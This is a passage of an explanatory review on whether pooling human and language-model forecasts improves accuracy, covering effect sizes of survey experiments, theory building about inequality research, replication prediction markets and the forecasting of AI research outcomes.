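Averaging helped because GPT-4 and the laypeople made partly different errors, and the three correlations are enough to estimate how different. Assume that the two sets of forecasts have equal spread. Let a be the correlation between GPT-4's forecasts and the measured effects, b the same for the laypeople, and ρ the correlation between the two sets of forecasts. The correlation between their average and the measured effects is then

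c = (a + b) / √(2 + 2ρ).

Averaging helps less as ρ rises. With a = 0.85, b = 0.79 and c = 0.88, √(2 + 2ρ) is 1.64/0.88, or about 1.86, so ρ is about 0.74.

A correlation of 0.74 sounds like a great deal of overlap, but most of it arises because both forecasts track the truth. Two forecasts that agreed for no other reason would correlate at a × b, which is 0.67. To isolate the rest, we can calculate the partial correlation, which measures how far the forecasts still go together among experiments with the same actual effect:

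(ρ − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) = (0.737 − 0.672) / 0.323 ≈ 0.2.

This second number corresponds to error correlation. At 0.2, knowing that GPT-4 had overestimated an effect would be little help in predicting whether the laypeople had too.

The estimate is rough, but the forecast errors do not look strongly correlated. Because the published correlations have only two decimals, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3. The estimate also assumes that both sets of forecasts have equal spread. If GPT-4's forecasts had twice the spread of the laypeople's, the partial correlation would be about 0.25, and if the laypeople's had twice the spread of GPT-4's, it would be close to zero. Chance variation in the experiments pushes the estimate up, because both forecasts look too high when an experiment happens to measure too small an effect.

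The weaker of two judges deserves some weight whenever ρ is below b/a. Here ρ is 0.74, well below the threshold of 0.93, so the laypeople's forecasts should count. Under the same assumptions, the best possible weights would raise the correlation only slightly, from 0.880 with equal weights to 0.884, because the two sources were similarly accurate.

### The version in *Nature*

The study appeared in *Nature* in 2026 with a slightly different archive, which still has 70 experiments but now includes 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The preprint described GPT-4 as "equaling or surpassing" human forecasters, while the *Nature* version more cautiously describes its accuracy as similar to that of pooled human forecasts. Correlations were also high for several prominent open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the result does not depend on one company's product.

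The new abstract also states that the forecasts systematically overestimated effect sizes. Steve Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology who wrote a commentary on the *Nature* version, says the predicted effects were around twice the real ones. This hardly matters to a health agency choosing the best of ten vaccination messages, because doubling every forecast leaves the messages' ranking unchanged. It matters a lot for planning a study, because the number of participants needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size. A researcher who relied on a doubled forecast would therefore recruit about a quarter of the people required.

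According to Bickley's commentary, the paper still reports that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. The commentary gives no figures for this result, so the correlation of 0.88 and the error of 4.7 points come from the preprint, which used a slightly different set of effects.

GPT-4 is also an old model now. A later reanalysis of these survey experiments with GPT-5 provides evidence on how much a crowd can still add to a model's predictions.

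### Forecasts by experts

Laypeople are unusual partners for a model on this task because the experiments measured how ordinary Americans respond to a text or a question, and the forecasters, as ordinary people themselves, could partly consult their own reactions. Experts may be less able to do this and rely more on their knowledge of earlier studies, much of which a language model has also read, so their errors might overlap more with the model's. Experts might also be more accurate than laypeople, which would make them more useful partners. The result with laypeople doesn't show whether that accuracy would outweigh the overlap in errors.

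Hewitt, Ashokkumar and their co-authors compared GPT-4 with experts using megastudies, large experiments that test many treatments at once on the same outcome. The preprint covered nine megastudies with 346 effects, and the *Nature* version covers 15 with 606 effects. GPT-4's correlations were lower for the megastudies than in the main archive, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters.

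A lower correlation can come from less variation in the actual effects rather than from worse forecasts. The treatments in a megastudy are all meant to change the same outcome, so their effects are likely to differ less than effects from 70 unrelated experiments. If a forecaster's errors stayed the same size while the spread of the actual effects halved, a correlation of 0.85 would fall to about 0.63. Choosing the best of several similar treatments is harder than telling strong effects from weak ones across a whole field, but it is closer to the decision researchers usually face.

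An earlier test had found experts and GPT-4 equally close. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, used a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. They compared forecasts of its effect sizes from 119 experts, GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. The experts' pooled forecasts had a correlation of 0.87 with the results, and GPT-4's had a correlation of 0.89. GPT-3.5 managed only 0.07, so one generation of models made the difference between useless and expert-level forecasts. (In a second study, the forecasters could consult a chatbot, which is a test of advice instead of aggregation.)

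When two sources are this close in accuracy, their average has a good chance of beating both, but only if their errors differ. If the experts' and GPT-4's errors had a correlation of 0.2, like those of GPT-4 and the laypeople, then by the formula above a simple average of their predictions would have a correlation of about 0.92 with the results. With an error correlation of 0.8, the average would reach only 0.89, the same as GPT-4 alone. The two published correlations are consistent with either case. Since all the effects came from one experiment, even a clear answer about whether averaging helps might not apply to other experiments.

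### Scholars and models on research about inequality

In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) gave the same forecasting problems to 73 scholars (13 professors and 60 doctoral students) and 25 widely used language models. Seventeen of the scholars had published on racial or gender inequality. The "complementary strengths" in the title are differences in what the two groups do well, not complementarity.

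The contributors predicted which features of an academic paper are associated with discussing racial inequality in its title or abstract, and then did the same for gender inequality. There were 13 candidate features, such as the estimated share of women among the authors and whether the paper appeared in a social science journal. For each topic, contributors chose the five features they expected to be most predictive (the main effects) and said whether each would make such a discussion more or less likely. They also chose three interactions, which are pairs of features whose combined effect differs from what their separate effects would suggest. This was much harder because 13 features form 78 possible pairs.

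The answers came from about 80,000 papers for race and 95,000 for gender, published between 2005 and 2021. Li and colleagues fitted 1,000 random forests, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, to repeated subsamples of the papers. They kept the features that most consistently ranked as important and used logistic regression to find the direction of each. The resulting benchmark records correlations, so a theory could be right about what causes scholars to write about inequality and still score badly, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

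The accuracy score is the cosine similarity between a contributor's choices and the benchmark. For main effects, this is the number of correct features given the right direction minus the number of correct features given the wrong direction, all divided by five. Interactions are scored the same way, with three choices. Guessing scores 0 on average, and perfect answers score 1.

| Task | Average scholar | Average model | Scholars pooled | Models pooled |
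|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, main effects | 0.411 | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.475 |
| Gender, main effects | 0.578 | 0.624 | 0.731 | 0.693 |
| Race, interactions | 0.128 | 0.400 | 0.348 | 0.528 |
| Gender, interactions | −0.005 | −0.013 | −0.009 | −0.017 |

Individually, the models did as well as the scholars or better. They tied with the scholars on the main effects for race, had a small but significant lead on the main effects for gender (P = 0.026) and had a large lead on the interactions for race (P < 0.001). Neither the models nor the scholars as a whole did better than chance on the interactions for gender, though the 17 scholars who had published on inequality may have. They averaged 0.118, compared with −0.042 for the other scholars (P = 0.038). Li and colleagues warn against relying on this result, which is one of many comparisons and rests on a small group. The models significantly outscored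 these 17 scholars on two of the other three tasks.

The scholars may have predicted less accurately than they could have, because they received authorship for taking part but no reward for accuracy. Most seem to have taken the survey seriously, though, since they spent a median of more than two hours on it, excluding two people who clicked through in under 20 minutes.

### Theories that looked better than they predicted

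Each contributor also wrote explanations for the predictions and drew causal diagrams for the main effects. The results give little support for using the quality of an explanation to judge whose forecast to trust.

The models' theories were longer and more elaborate than the scholars'. Before seeing the results, the models wrote about 270 to 300 words per theory, compared with 120 to 130 for the scholars, and their diagrams contained about five latent variables (causes that nobody observes directly), compared with two. Two professors rated samples of the theories on qualities such as causal reasoning and creativity, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them, and scored the models' theories higher. GPT-5.5 rated all 784 theories, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.82 with the professors'.

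Among both scholars and models, contributors with more complex theories were no more accurate than those with simpler ones. But GPT-5.5 gave higher ratings to theories with more causal paths and more words. Li and colleagues call the models' complexity partly "ornamental". Someone choosing between a scholar's forecast and a model's based on their explanations would probably choose the model most of the time. For the main effects for race, that would be barely better than choosing at random.

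After seeing the benchmark, all contributors could revise their theories. The models changed theirs 42 percent more than the scholars did, measured by change in the text's meaning. Scholars revised more when their predictions had been more wrong, but the size of a model's revision had no clear relation to its error. Li and colleagues suspect that the models were writing a new answer to a longer prompt rather than correcting an old belief. If so, a large revision by a model is poor evidence that its first theory was bad.

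### What pooling adds

When Li and colleagues pooled the predictions, the scholars moved ahead of the models on the main effects for both race and gender. For race, where the average scholar and the average model were level, the pooled scholars scored 0.584 and the pooled models 0.475 (P = 0.023). For gender, where the average scholar was behind, the pooled scholars scored 0.731 and the pooled models 0.693, but the difference was not significant (P = 0.206). The pooled models still led on the interactions for race, though not significantly (P = 0.174).

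Aggregation gain is the accuracy of a pooled prediction minus the average accuracy of its members. On the main effects for race, it was 0.173 for the scholars and 0.059 for the models. It is a lower standard than complementarity because it compares the pool with its average member, and the best member may be much more accurate.

Averaging two forecasts helps more when the forecasters make different mistakes. For example, two forecasters each choose five features and get three right, so both score 0.6. They share two correct choices, and each has one that the other lacks. If their wrong choices are all different, the average of their predictions scores 0.72, because the two features they agree on are correct and count double, while each wrong choice counts only once. If they make the same two wrong choices, those errors also count double, and the average scores only 0.63.

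For larger groups there is an exact formula, which follows from the way Li and colleagues define their scores. Every individual prediction contains the same number of choices, so

pooled accuracy = average accuracy / √s, where s = 1/n + (1 − 1/n)(1 − D).

Here n is the number of members, and D is the group's prediction diversity, 1 minus the average similarity between two members' predictions. On the main effects for race, D was 0.511 for the scholars and 0.243 for the models. The formula gives 0.411/0.704 = 0.584 for the scholars and 0.416/0.876 = 0.475 for the models, exactly the reported scores. The two groups had nearly equal average accuracy, so the scholars' entire lead comes from their greater diversity.

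The formula also shows that the scholars' lead is not due to their larger number, 73 against 25 models. With 25 scholars the pooled score would still be about 0.58, and even two scholars would typically score about 0.48, as much as all 25 models together. An unlimited number of similar models would score only 0.478. When Li and colleagues compared random groups of equal size, from 2 to 25 members, the scholars still did better on main effects at every size.

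Pooling diverse predictions improves accuracy only if the individual predictions are already somewhat accurate on average. The scholars' predictions were far more diverse than the models' on the interactions for gender too, but their average accuracy was zero, and pooling left it at zero. On the interactions for race, pooling nearly tripled the scholars' score, from 0.128 to 0.348, but they still trailed the models because their score before pooling was so much lower.

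The models' similarity to one another fits the neuroscience results, where the same questions were hard for different models. Their theories were also more alike than the scholars' were. When Li and colleagues measured how far each explanation was in meaning from its group's average, the scholars' explanations were about 2.4 times as far away as the models'. Li and colleagues suggest that the models may be similar because every large model already combines much the same body of text, so a second one adds little new information.

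There are reasons not to rely heavily on the scholars' pooled lead. Li and colleagues did not preregister the aggregation analyses, and only one of the four differences between the pools was significant. The lead also comes more from the size and variety of the whole group than from specialist knowledge. When pooled, the 17 published scholars scored 0.532 on the main effects for race, which was not significantly different from the models (P = 0.18). The scoring may also contribute to the lead. Individuals had to name exactly five features with equal weight, but a pool can spread its weight over all 13, which helps a diverse group most. The gap might be different if each pool also had to name five features.

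### A crowd of scholars and models

Li and colleagues pooled the scholars and the models separately. Individual models did better on some tasks and the pooled scholars did better on one, but the study did not test complementarity because it left crowds that mix scholars and models to future research.

Still, the published scores can be used to work out when combining scholars and models would improve predictions. On the main effects for race, the scholars' pooled prediction is better than the models'. Adding the models with the right weight would improve it if the cosine similarity between the two pooled predictions were below 0.475/0.584, or about 0.81. Giving the two groups equal weight would help only if the similarity were below about 0.60. On the interactions for race, the models do better, and giving the scholars some weight would help if the similarity were below 0.66.

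Both groups made some of the same errors. The estimated share of Asian authors was among the strongest predictors of discussions of gender inequality, but only 6 of the 98 contributors chose it, so at least 19 of the 25 models and at least 67 of the 73 scholars missed it. Li and colleagues describe this as thinking in silos, because both groups expected gender-related features to predict writing about gender and race-related features to predict writing about race.

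Many contributors also misjudged the direction of the interaction between a high share of female authors and publication in a social science journal. They expected the two to reinforce each other, but the benchmark has the opposite sign. Of those who chose this pair, 82 percent got the direction wrong on the race task and all did on the gender task, so no weighting of the two groups would correct the error.

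Li and colleagues propose testing teams of "one AI, many humans", which they think may outperform all-human teams, all-model teams, and teams of one person with many models. Their results give this idea some support. The models resemble one another so closely that the first would contribute most of what 25 could, while each additional scholar would still add something different. How much the first model adds depends on its similarity to the scholars, which is not in the published tables. But the predictions of all 98 contributors are public, so anyone could calculate the accuracy of a mixed crowd without a new experiment.

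## Predicting which published findings will replicate

A replication repeats a published study on new data to see whether the finding holds. Most large replication projects count an attempt as successful if the new result is statistically significant and in the same direction as the original. About half of attempts in the social and behavioural sciences succeed, and each takes time and money, so good forecasts would help funders choose which findings to check. The outcome is yes or no, as on BrainBench, but forecasters usually give a probability, so their answers can be averaged.

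### How a market turns trades into a probability

Since 2012, researchers have often collected expert forecasts through prediction markets. Each finding has a contract that pays one token if the finding replicates and nothing if it doesn't. A trader who thinks the chance of replication is 70 percent should pay up to 0.70 tokens for it. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) explains that the final price can therefore serve, with some caveats, as the group's probability that the finding will replicate.

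Traders in these markets buy from a computer program, which sets the price by a logarithmic market scoring rule. If traders hold x more contracts for replication than against it, a contract for replication costs

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x/b)).

The constant b, called the liquidity, determines how many contracts it takes to move the price. The price starts at 0.50. Suppose b is 10 and the first trader believes the finding has a 70 percent chance of replicating. The trader expects to profit from buying until the price reaches 0.70, which takes about 8.5 contracts and costs 5.1 tokens. If the finding replicates, the trader gets 8.5 tokens back. A second trader who puts the chance at 40 percent will then buy contracts against replication and push the price back down.

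In a prediction market, people who are unsure whether a finding will replicate can choose not to trade, and those who bet the most money move the price furthest. The price therefore gives more weight to confident traders without their having to state how confident they are, though a rich or reckless trader can move it as much as a well-informed one.

### Experts, p-values and the wording of papers

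Gordon and colleagues pooled four such projects, covering 103 findings. If a price of 0.50 or more counts as a prediction of success, the markets were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for surveys of the same people. The experts were too optimistic, since the average market price was 0.63 but only 49 percent of the findings replicated. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in a newer set of replications, where the predicted rate was 70 percent and the actual rate was 57 percent.

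A simple rule based on a study's p-value does almost as well as the market. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong if there were no real effect, so a low one suggests that the finding will hold. Replication Index's *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021) reports that predicting success whenever the p-value is below 0.005 is right for 72 percent of the same 103 findings. In a regression with both predictors, each added information that the other lacked. Among findings with the same market prediction, those with p-values below 0.005 had about four times the odds of replicating as the rest.

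This looks promising for combinations, but it is less clear that they improve accuracy. For the 54 findings in social psychology, Replication Index tried a rule that predicts success only when the market and a second p-value formula both predict it. By its counts, the combined rule gets 45 findings right, compared with 41 for the market alone. But the 0.005 rule alone gets 44, and Replication Index chose the combination after seeing the results.

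*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* describes a market that combined a formula with human judgement. The organisers set each claim's starting price from the original p-value and then let people trade. The starting prices classified 76 percent of the claims correctly, and the final prices 69 percent. Judging by the reported correlations and p-values, there were only about 30 replications, so the drop amounts to roughly two claims, but the traders did not visibly improve on the formula.

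A more refined p-value formula has matched the accuracy of prediction markets. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (Vu and Faridani, 2026) uses the test statistics of a field's published studies to estimate how large the true effects in that field tend to be, then calculates how likely a finding with a given p-value is to replicate. By this method, only about a quarter of experimental economics results with p-values of 0.05 would replicate if the new study were as large as the original.

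Vu and Faridani compared forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the finding replicated, 0 if it failed). Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Across 70 findings, the formula scored 0.216 and the markets 0.220, effectively a tie. The formula did better in economics and the markets did better on social science studies from *Nature* and *Science*, so the two may have somewhat different strengths, but Vu and Faridani did not test a combination.

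Yang, Wu and Uzzi (2020), in *Estimating the deep replicability of scientific findings using human and artificial intelligence*, predicted replication from the wording of papers instead of their statistics. According to Kellogg Insight's *How AI Can Help Weed Out Faulty Scientific Research* (2020), their system first learned which words appear near one another in two million scientific abstracts. It then learned to separate replicable from non-replicable work using the full text of 96 psychology papers, 60 percent of which had failed to replicate. On hundreds of other papers, it was right 65 to 78 percent of the time, about as often as prediction markets. Uzzi thought scientists' doubts about an experiment might affect how they describe it.

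Yang and colleagues mainly compare the model with the markets, despite their paper's title, but they also discuss combining human and machine judgment to raise confidence in research. Charles Twardy, who led a large forecasting project called Replication Markets, was more specific. He thought that 80 to 90 percent accuracy should be possible, partly because simple models of p-values and of text do nearly as well as markets "with different predictions" (Twardy, 2021).

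Text models' predictions may differ from expert forecasts partly because of noise, which might undo this advantage. *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* (Mottelson and Kontogiorgos, 2023) examined a successor model trained on 388 replicated studies and found duplicate papers in its training data. The model's predictions also correlated with features such as language style, which do not make a finding replicable.

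### Software agents trading beside researchers

In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) directly tested combining software agents and researchers by putting them in the same markets. They ran the markets in April 2023 on 30 findings whose replication results were not yet public.

The agents are much simpler than language models. A program turns each paper into 41 numbers that describe features such as its statistical evidence, authors, journal and funding. Each agent represents one of 402 past replications. It buys only contracts for replication if the original paper replicated, and only contracts against if it failed. An agent may buy when the new paper's numbers are close enough to those of its own paper, depending also on the current price. A new paper that resembles many successful ones therefore attracts buyers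 that push up the price of contracts for replication. During training, agents that made money stayed in the market and produced slightly altered copies of themselves.

The 97 human traders were doctoral students, faculty members and people with doctorates working outside universities. Each event covered five findings from one field and lasted 12 hours, and the traders received the full papers two days before it. Human traders had $25 for each finding and kept their final balance from one of the five, picked at random. Each agent had $500, enough to keep it from running out.

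Chakravorti and colleagues ran a market with agents alone, one with researchers alone and a hybrid with both in economics, sociology and psychology. The other three fields had no market with researchers alone, so their results show only whether the hybrid beat the agents, and complementarity requires it to beat the researchers too. The table gives the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the final price and the outcome.

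| Field | Researchers alone | Hybrid | Agents alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.414 | 0.411 | 0.452 |
| Sociology | 0.536 | 0.424 | 0.472 |
| Psychology | 0.378 | 0.523 | 0.528 |
| Marketing | – | 0.490 | 0.430 |
| Political science | – | 0.386 | 0.480 |
| Education | – | 0.488 | 0.458 |

Across the three fields with all the conditions, Chakravorti and colleagues' hybrid markets had a lower average error (0.453) than the agents (0.484) but a higher one than the researchers (0.443). These results contradict their conclusion that hybrid markets "consistently matched or outperformed" both alternatives. Outside reviewers, one of them under a pseudonym, made the same objection in July 2026 in *PREreview of Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chocolate Lobster, Huang and colleagues, 2026). They pointed out that the researchers did far better than the hybrid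 in psychology, and that even the agents did better than the hybrid in marketing and education.

The reviewers also noticed that the agents predicted success for all 30 findings, at prices between 0.61 and 0.76. The agents' average price was 0.67 for the 17 findings that replicated and 0.66 for the 13 that failed, so their prices barely distinguished the two groups. This makes the agents a weak baseline, yet the hybrid did slightly worse than them on one measure. If a price above 0.50 counts as a prediction of success, the agents were right on 17 of the 30 findings and the hybrid on 16.

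### One doubtful price

The hybrid's lead over the researchers in sociology depends on one finding, labelled x0pA, which did replicate. The table lists the researchers' final price for it as 0.23 but their prediction as "replicated", which would require a price above 0.50, so one of the two entries must be wrong. The researchers' published error in sociology, 0.536, is based on the price of 0.23. If the true price was 0.77 and someone recorded the price of the opposite contract, their error falls to 0.428, almost the same as the hybrid's 0.424.

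Mean absolute error is also a poor test of complementarity here. When the outcome is 0 or 1 and both forecasts lie in between, they always miss in the same direction. The error of their average is therefore the average of their errors, which cannot be lower than the smaller error. The measure also rewards false certainty. A price of 1 on all 30 findings would have had an error of 0.433, lower than the agents' 0.470 and the hybrid's 0.454.

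The Brier score avoids both problems, and the published prices are enough to calculate it for the 15 findings with all three markets. They are also enough to score a simple average of the agents' and researchers' separate prices.

| Forecast | Brier score with x0pA at 0.23 | Brier score with x0pA at 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents alone | 0.262 | 0.262 |
| Hybrid market | 0.258 | 0.258 |
| Researchers alone | 0.244 | 0.208 |
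| Average of agents and researchers | 0.239 | 0.223 |

If the published price is correct, the plain average of the agents' and researchers' forecasts is slightly better than either alone, which would be complementarity. If the other price is correct, averaging in the agents' forecasts makes the researchers' forecasts worse. The result therefore depends on whether the published price is a typing error. With either price, the hybrid market did worse than the researchers alone, and worse than a forecaster who always says 50 percent.

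In 8 of the 15 cases, the hybrid market's price was outside the range between the agents' price and the researchers' price, so trading together did not simply average the two groups' prices. For one psychology study that failed to replicate, the researchers alone had traded the price down to 0.17, but it finished at 0.57 in the hybrid market. Chakravorti and colleagues tuned the market to balance the influence of people and agents, but agents that never ran out of money probably still outweighed what the researchers knew in some cases.

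Fifteen findings are too few to rank the methods. The average difference in absolute error between the hybrid and the researchers is 0.01, with a standard error of about 0.06, and any single field has only five findings. The number of active researchers may also have been smaller than the headcount, since Chakravorti and colleagues report that a good number of participants in several markets made no trades. The experiment shows that people and agents can trade together, but it gives no good reason to think that these agents improved the researchers' forecasts.

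### The SCORE programme

The 30 test findings came from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA funded from 2019 to find faster ways of judging research. Its staff sampled claims from 3,900 papers in the social and behavioural sciences. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that replication was attempted for 164 papers and succeeded for 49 percent of them.

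Two SCORE teams collected human forecasts. Twardy's team used surveys and markets, while the repliCATS team had small groups discuss each claim and then combined their estimates with a formula. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compared both sets of forecasts with the results of 37 replications. Both methods had a median AUC of 0.76. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen finding that replicated had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that failed, so guessing gives 0.50. The New York Times (2026) reported that the experts were right about three-quarters of the time on a larger set of 132 replications.

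Three other teams built AI systems. One of these teams, at Pennsylvania State University, used markets of software agents and was led by a co-author of the hybrid study. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that the systems "failed to discriminate between replicable and non-replicable claims".

Part of the reason may be that the teams trained the systems to predict how human experts would rate a claim, because few replication results existed at the time. Such a system is a poor partner for those experts, since it would repeat all of their errors if it imitated their judgments perfectly and would mostly add noise if it imitated them badly.

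### Language models and other newer forecasters

Automated forecasts have improved since then. In 2025 the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that coordinated SCORE's replications, opened a competition for automated methods of any kind, including language models. Each team received the text of a claim, details of the article and some key statistics, and had to estimate the probability that the claim would replicate (Center for Open Science, *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, 2025).

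| Round | Teams | Claims scored | Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 132 | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | 130 | 15 |
| 3 | 15 | 41 | 8 |

The preprint *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66 and median accuracy from 51 to 63 percent between the challenge's first two rounds. Teams could train on the first round's results before entering the second. In the second round, about 78 percent of claims with scores in the top fifth replicated, compared with 33 percent of those in the bottom fifth. The Center for Open Science still wants Brier scores consistently below 0.20 before it would consider automated prediction workable.

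The competition did not combine these forecasts with human ones, but their AUCs give an estimate of what a combination could gain. The estimate assumes that the experts' forecasts have an AUC of 0.76, that a typical second-round model has 0.66, and that both follow bell-shaped distributions. As with the distorted photographs, the model should get positive weight only if the correlation between the two, among findings with the same outcome, is below about 0.58. The best combination would reach an AUC of 0.79 with no correlation and 0.77 with a correlation of 0.3. This is only a rough guide, because the experts' and models' AUCs come from different sets of claims and the top models did better than the median. It suggests that a typical model could help the experts a little, even though it is clearly less accurate.

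Other work uses language models as stand-ins for the participants in a study, much as GPT-4 simulated survey respondents. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) had four models generate answers for 14 studies, then checked whether the simulated data supported the original findings. The best model, Mistral 7B, had an F1 score of 77 percent. F1 combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. Nine of the 14 studies had replicated, so if "replicates" is the positive answer, always predicting it would score 78 percent. Results from 14 studies and small models are weak evidence of what current models could do.

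Language models may be more useful for the related task of reanalysing a study's original data to check whether the published result can be reproduced. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, had models do this for 180 published studies and concluded that the models can support audits but not replace expert judgment. A finding can pass this check and still fail to replicate with new participants, so the check is not itself a forecast of replication, though its result could inform one.

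Experts and automated forecasters have also both been too optimistic about replication, and averaging their forecasts cannot remove this shared error. The expert markets overestimated the replication rate by about 13 percentage points, and the chatbot-free agents of Chakravorti and colleagues overestimated it by about 10. In the third round of the competition, the claims that the teams rated most likely to replicate did so much less often than predicted. The Center for Open Science suggests that the teams may have relied on the earlier replication rates of 52 and 55 percent, whereas the rate for the new claims, which came from health behaviour research, was 46 percent. Lowering every forecast by a fixed amount would correct this optimism only if the forecaster already knew roughly how many findings in the new field would replicate.

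## Predicting which AI research ideas and new ventures will succeed

Experts can fail to improve a model's predictions because they know too little about the answer, or because the model's predictions already reflect what they know. Two contests that models won by a wide margin seem to illustrate these problems. In a contest to predict which AI research ideas would succeed, experienced researchers did no better than chance. In a contest to rank new ventures, the best investor showed some skill, but averaging this investor's ranking with the best model's gave a less accurate ranking than the model's alone.

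### Choosing between two AI research ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built a test from pairs of research methods. Each question describes a research goal and two methods, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its safety rules. The task is to pick the method that won on more benchmarks (standard tests). A language model extracted the methods and their scores from conference papers, and students checked the 1,585 test pairs against the papers. Each pair includes at least one idea published after June 2024, when the training data of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ended.

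The forecasting system is GPT-4.1 with a search agent and fine-tuning. The agent finds related earlier papers, summarises them and discards the irrelevant ones. On 600 of the pairs, summaries of whole papers raised accuracy from 42 to 53 percent, while summaries of abstracts alone lowered it to 39. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, which means training it further, on 6,000 older pairs with known winners. This made the larger difference, raising accuracy on the full test set from about 52 to 77 percent. The gain disappeared when they trained the model to write out its reasoning before answering.

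Wen and colleagues' scoring makes models without fine-tuning look worse than they are. They describe these models as no better than random guessing, but they asked each model every question twice, with the two ideas in opposite orders, and counted the answer as correct only if it was right both times. Guessing at random each time would score 25 percent under this rule, not 50. If GPT-4.1 changed its answer on a fifth of the pairs, for example, it must have been right on about 65 percent of the others.

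A system could also score well by picking the newer idea, because authors rarely publish a new method that loses to older ones. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy was about the same whether the newer or the older idea had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not mislead the system either. They then had a language model suggest other features the system might be relying on, such as complexity, and tested 289 of them. On average, the system was right 81 percent of the time when the feature favoured the winning idea and 69 percent when it favoured the loser. The system seems to rely on such features to some extent, but it also does well without them.

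The system was also right on 21 of 33 pairs (63.6 percent) that compared an unpublished idea with an existing method. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each of these ideas for an earlier study, which is why there are so few. Random guessing would get at least 21 right about 8 percent of the time. The paper does not report how often the existing method won, so always choosing the existing method might have been as accurate.

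### The 25 experts

To compare the fine-tuned system with people, Wen and colleagues asked 25 natural language processing researchers to judge 45 of the test pairs, divided among five topics such as reasoning and alignment. Five researchers judged each pair independently, each spending about nine minutes on it. About two thirds of the researchers had published on the topic they judged. The researchers' majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9 percent), while the system was right on 29 (64.4 percent).

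The size of this lead is uncertain. If the experts' and the system's errors were unrelated, the system alone would be right on about 15 pairs and the experts alone on about 8. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The system's 77 percent on the full test set is firmer evidence of its skill, but no experts answered those questions. Double-order scoring applied only to the system, so its true lead may be larger than measured.

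Wen and colleagues also picked the best researcher in each topic after seeing the answers, which raised the human score to 60 percent. That score is not evidence of skill, because if five people each answered nine questions by tossing coins, the best of them would get 69 percent right on average. The researchers sided with their group's majority 75 percent of the time, which is not much more than the 69 percent expected from groups of five people tossing coins.

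### What near-chance experts can add

Wen and colleagues did not combine the experts' answers with the system's. If the experts were guessing, combining the answers could not have helped. The experts would disagree with the system on half the pairs, and the system would be right on 64 percent of those, so siding with the experts would usually replace a right answer with a wrong one. The weighting formula gives a judge with no skill a weight of zero, or a negative weight if the judge's errors overlap with the model's.

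But the experts' score of 22 out of 45 is compatible with a true accuracy of anywhere from about 35 to 63 percent, so it does not prove that they were guessing. If the true accuracy of their majority vote were 60 percent, the best combination of that vote with the system's judgments would score about 67 percent with no correlation between the two, and 65 percent with a correlation of 0.33.

An average near 50 percent can also hide useful knowledge of a subfield. Suppose a fifth of the pairs in a test fall within a researcher's narrow specialty, and the researcher gets 80 percent of those right and guesses on the rest. The researcher's overall accuracy would be 56 percent, which could not be distinguished from guessing on a test with 45 pairs. Using the researcher's answers within the specialty and the system's everywhere else would raise accuracy from the system's 64.4 percent to 67.5 percent.

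A majority vote can hide such a specialist. If one member of a group of five is right 80 percent of the time and the other four guess, their vote is right only 61 percent of the time. To make better use of the specialist, a group needs some way to recognise which pairs the specialist judges well. Confidence ratings made this possible in the neuroscience teams, where humans improved the models' predictions even though they were less accurate than the models. Wen and colleagues asked for a choice and a written reason, but not a confidence rating.

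The researchers often chose the more mathematically complex of two ideas even when it was the worse one. A formula that combines their votes with the system's could correct for this error by giving less weight to votes for the more complex idea.

### Smaller and newer models

Much smaller models can learn this task too. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built 11,488 pairs from the leaderboards of Papers with Code, a website that ranked methods by their benchmark scores. They trained models with 8 billion parameters on most of the pairs. The best one scored 77.1 percent on the rest, compared with 61.1 percent for GPT-5 without such training.

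That test was fairly close to the training data, because its ideas came from many of the same leaderboards and the same years. On newer pairs from outside language processing, the best trained version scored 49 percent and GPT-5 scored 46 percent, under strict scoring where random guessing scores 25 percent. On Wen and colleagues' test set, the best small model scored 67.5 percent. Mule and colleagues compare this with GPT-4.1's 51.4 percent before fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned system scored 77 percent. They did not test any experts.

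The small model that did best on that set also tended to give superficial reasons. It sometimes picked an idea for being more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates. Its explanations would not help an expert decide when to overrule it.

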